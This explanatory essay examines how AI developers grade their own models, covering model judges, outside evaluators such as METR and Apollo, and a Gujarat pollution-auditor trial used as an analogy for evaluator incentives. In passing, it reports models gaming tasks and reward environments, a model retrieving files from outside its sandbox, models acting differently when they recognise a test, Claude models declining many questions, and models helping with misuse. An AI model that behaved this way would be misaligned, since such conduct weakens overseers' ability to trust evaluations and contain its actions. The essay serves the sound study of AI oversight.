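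An outside reviewer would rarely get to read a company's internal discussions, so readers learned something from this review that they probably wouldn't have learned otherwise. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided what to publish. The review would get the lowest grade for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's independence scale.

### The case for using the developer's own models

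Developers need graders before a model's release, and sometimes during its training. Anthropic sampled training runs at every step to look for cheating, which requires a grader inside its own systems. Using its own model also helps keep data confidential. Some of the simulated sessions contain copies of Anthropic's internal code and records of its staff's real work, which the company would probably not want to send to a competitor.

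A developer that must keep its transcripts in-house can't use a competitor's online service as a judge, but it can still use an outside model by downloading one with public weights and running it on its own machines. The best of these models trail the best closed ones, but the developer can measure how much worse they are as judges.

There is good evidence that a grader's capability matters. Anthropic found that about half of its training environments for computer use rewarded cheating or made it possible. Its earlier checks had missed this partly because they relied on older models that couldn't find some of the tricks. Anthropic has since found that weaker models discover more of them when given more computation and better instructions. A capable judge doesn't have to be related to the model it grades, and Anthropic's choice of Mythos 5 to judge a newer model suggests that the judge doesn't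 have to be as capable as that model either.

Speed is the most practical argument for model judges. If a person needed half an hour per session, reading 4,100 sessions would take 2,050 hours, or about a year of full-time work for each model. A random sample of 400 would take 200 hours, which five people could do in a week. The developer could publish the judge's errors on that sample and still use the judge for the rest. If misconduct were rare, the sample would need to be larger or weighted.

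Human review can change a result considerably. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, initially estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring. Without those passes, the estimate was about 6 hours.

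These arguments justify using model judges on a large scale, and sometimes judges from the developer's own model family, but not publishing the results without the judge's error rates, because the developer can measure those without sharing any transcripts.

### What outside testers found

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal misalignment tests on each other's models, with some safeguards switched off. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, no model showed egregious misalignment. OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with misuse. In OpenAI's tests, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models invent facts.

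Anthropic's result for o3 is credible partly because it favoured a competitor. Its criticism of the other OpenAI models may be equally sound, but it needs more independent support because Anthropic had a commercial interest in making it. The exercise also involved only models already on the market, so it doesn't show that competitors would share unreleased models, for which developers most often have to rely on their own tests.

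Outside testers have also caught behaviour that internal tests missed. One of Anthropic's partners ran Fable 5.1 in an isolated sandbox and let it submit code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model submitted code that retrieved files from outside the sandbox. The partner searched its old records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident minor because the model hadn't hidden its actions or changed anything outside the test. But it acknowledged that its internal evaluations had missed this and several more serious incidents in cybersecurity tests, which external evaluators had caught.

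External evaluators can also make mistakes. The security firm Gray Swan tests Claude models against attackers who plant instructions in what the model reads. It discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" in its results for earlier system cards had allowed the model to reason before answering. The firm corrected the settings, and Anthropic disclosed the error.

Outside testers sometimes explain why a good score is weak evidence. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". The AI publication Transformer reports that Apollo, an outside lab, found low rates of misbehaviour but didn't consider them substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't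 establish reliability across settings.

Even if the judge correctly reports that the model behaved well in a test, the model may behave differently elsewhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic measures how often its newest model recognises a test but says little about how the model's behaviour changes as a result. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, Anthropic's judge found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

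### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The evaluator METR has reviewed the sections on whether AI could automate research and development. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and wrote an updated review to cover the changes.

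The next review covered Anthropic's August 2026 report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for research automation.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a less certain private version that METR had read. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In private, its best estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers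 better.

The issue here was how Anthropic chose to describe an uncertain number close to a threshold, not an error by a judge model. An outsider could question that choice only after seeing the private figures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude, but that review covers the chapter on misalignment, so it can't be compared with METR's.

METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows what such access involves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

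METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main measurement, on Anthropic's version of a public index of model capabilities, gave 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Using models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR could reach its own conclusion, but it depended on Anthropic for much of the data.

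Readers depend on METR in turn. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose the removal and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. By contrast, METR reports that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

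Reviews this thorough take too long to repeat for every release. Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), released the next version on 9 November. That gap of just under ten weeks was shorter than METR's stay. An outside evaluator could instead examine the developer's graders and methods once or twice a year and recheck a small sample of results for each release.

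### An experiment with pollution auditors

METR worked without a fee, but an evaluator that needs paying customers faces a conflict of interest. Unusually good evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories were required to have private auditors measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years:

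| | Control group | Reformed group |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Back-checks that the auditor knew to expect | None | Independent staff repeated a random sample of measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate readings, in the second year |

The researchers also had measurements repeated at some control factories to compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

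Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. In response, the factories reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the heaviest polluters. The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together.

In AI evaluation, the closest equivalent of a back-check would be to have a second evaluator regrade a random sample of stored runs and repeat some scenarios on the same version of the model. The first evaluator shouldn't know in advance which runs the second will check. This would cost far less than a second full evaluation and would produce the error rates that system cards often lack.

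The people who select the judge model, write its prompt and decide which results to publish respond to incentives much as the auditors did, although paying the model itself for accuracy makes no sense. If a developer can drop an evaluator that reports too many violations, evaluators have a reason to report fewer.

Other parts of the reform are harder to copy. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, but few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. Pollution has a physical measure with a legal limit, while experts disagree about what some safety tests measure. Evaluators may also make honest mistakes that no change in payment would correct. The trial is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can corrupt a verdict, but it doesn't show how accurate AI evaluations would be with better incentives.

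### What developers and lawmakers expect of outside review

In its playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to state exactly what claim a test supports, which system they tested and how much computation they allowed. It also asks them to explain how they checked for problems such as cheating, refusals and deliberate underperformance. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning for these checks. The playbook's list of details to publish doesn't include the grader's catch rate or false alarm rate, and a footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment.

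OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its own software for coding agents. This is reasonable for a capability test, because worse software could make the model look less able than it is. In a safety test, the developer's software would supply part of the evidence, so the evaluator would need a separate record of what the agent did.

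The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says outside assessors can check a developer's own work, test the model with their own methods, or contribute expertise the developer lacks. Repeating a developer's tests can reveal biases in the scoring, but assessors need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The forum acknowledges that cost and trade secrets often hinder this. It is describing its members' practices rather than setting a standard, and it holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones.

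Testing by a developer's own teams makes practical sense because they know their systems better than outside assessors do and can test them every day. But it leaves the developer to decide whether to invite an outside assessor, which one to invite and what the assessor may see.

Illinois will take the first of those decisions away from large developers. A law signed in July 2026 requires them to have independent audits every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any US state. If developers choose and pay the auditors and nobody repeats a sample of the auditors' tests, the audits will have the same weaknesses as Gujarat's old system.
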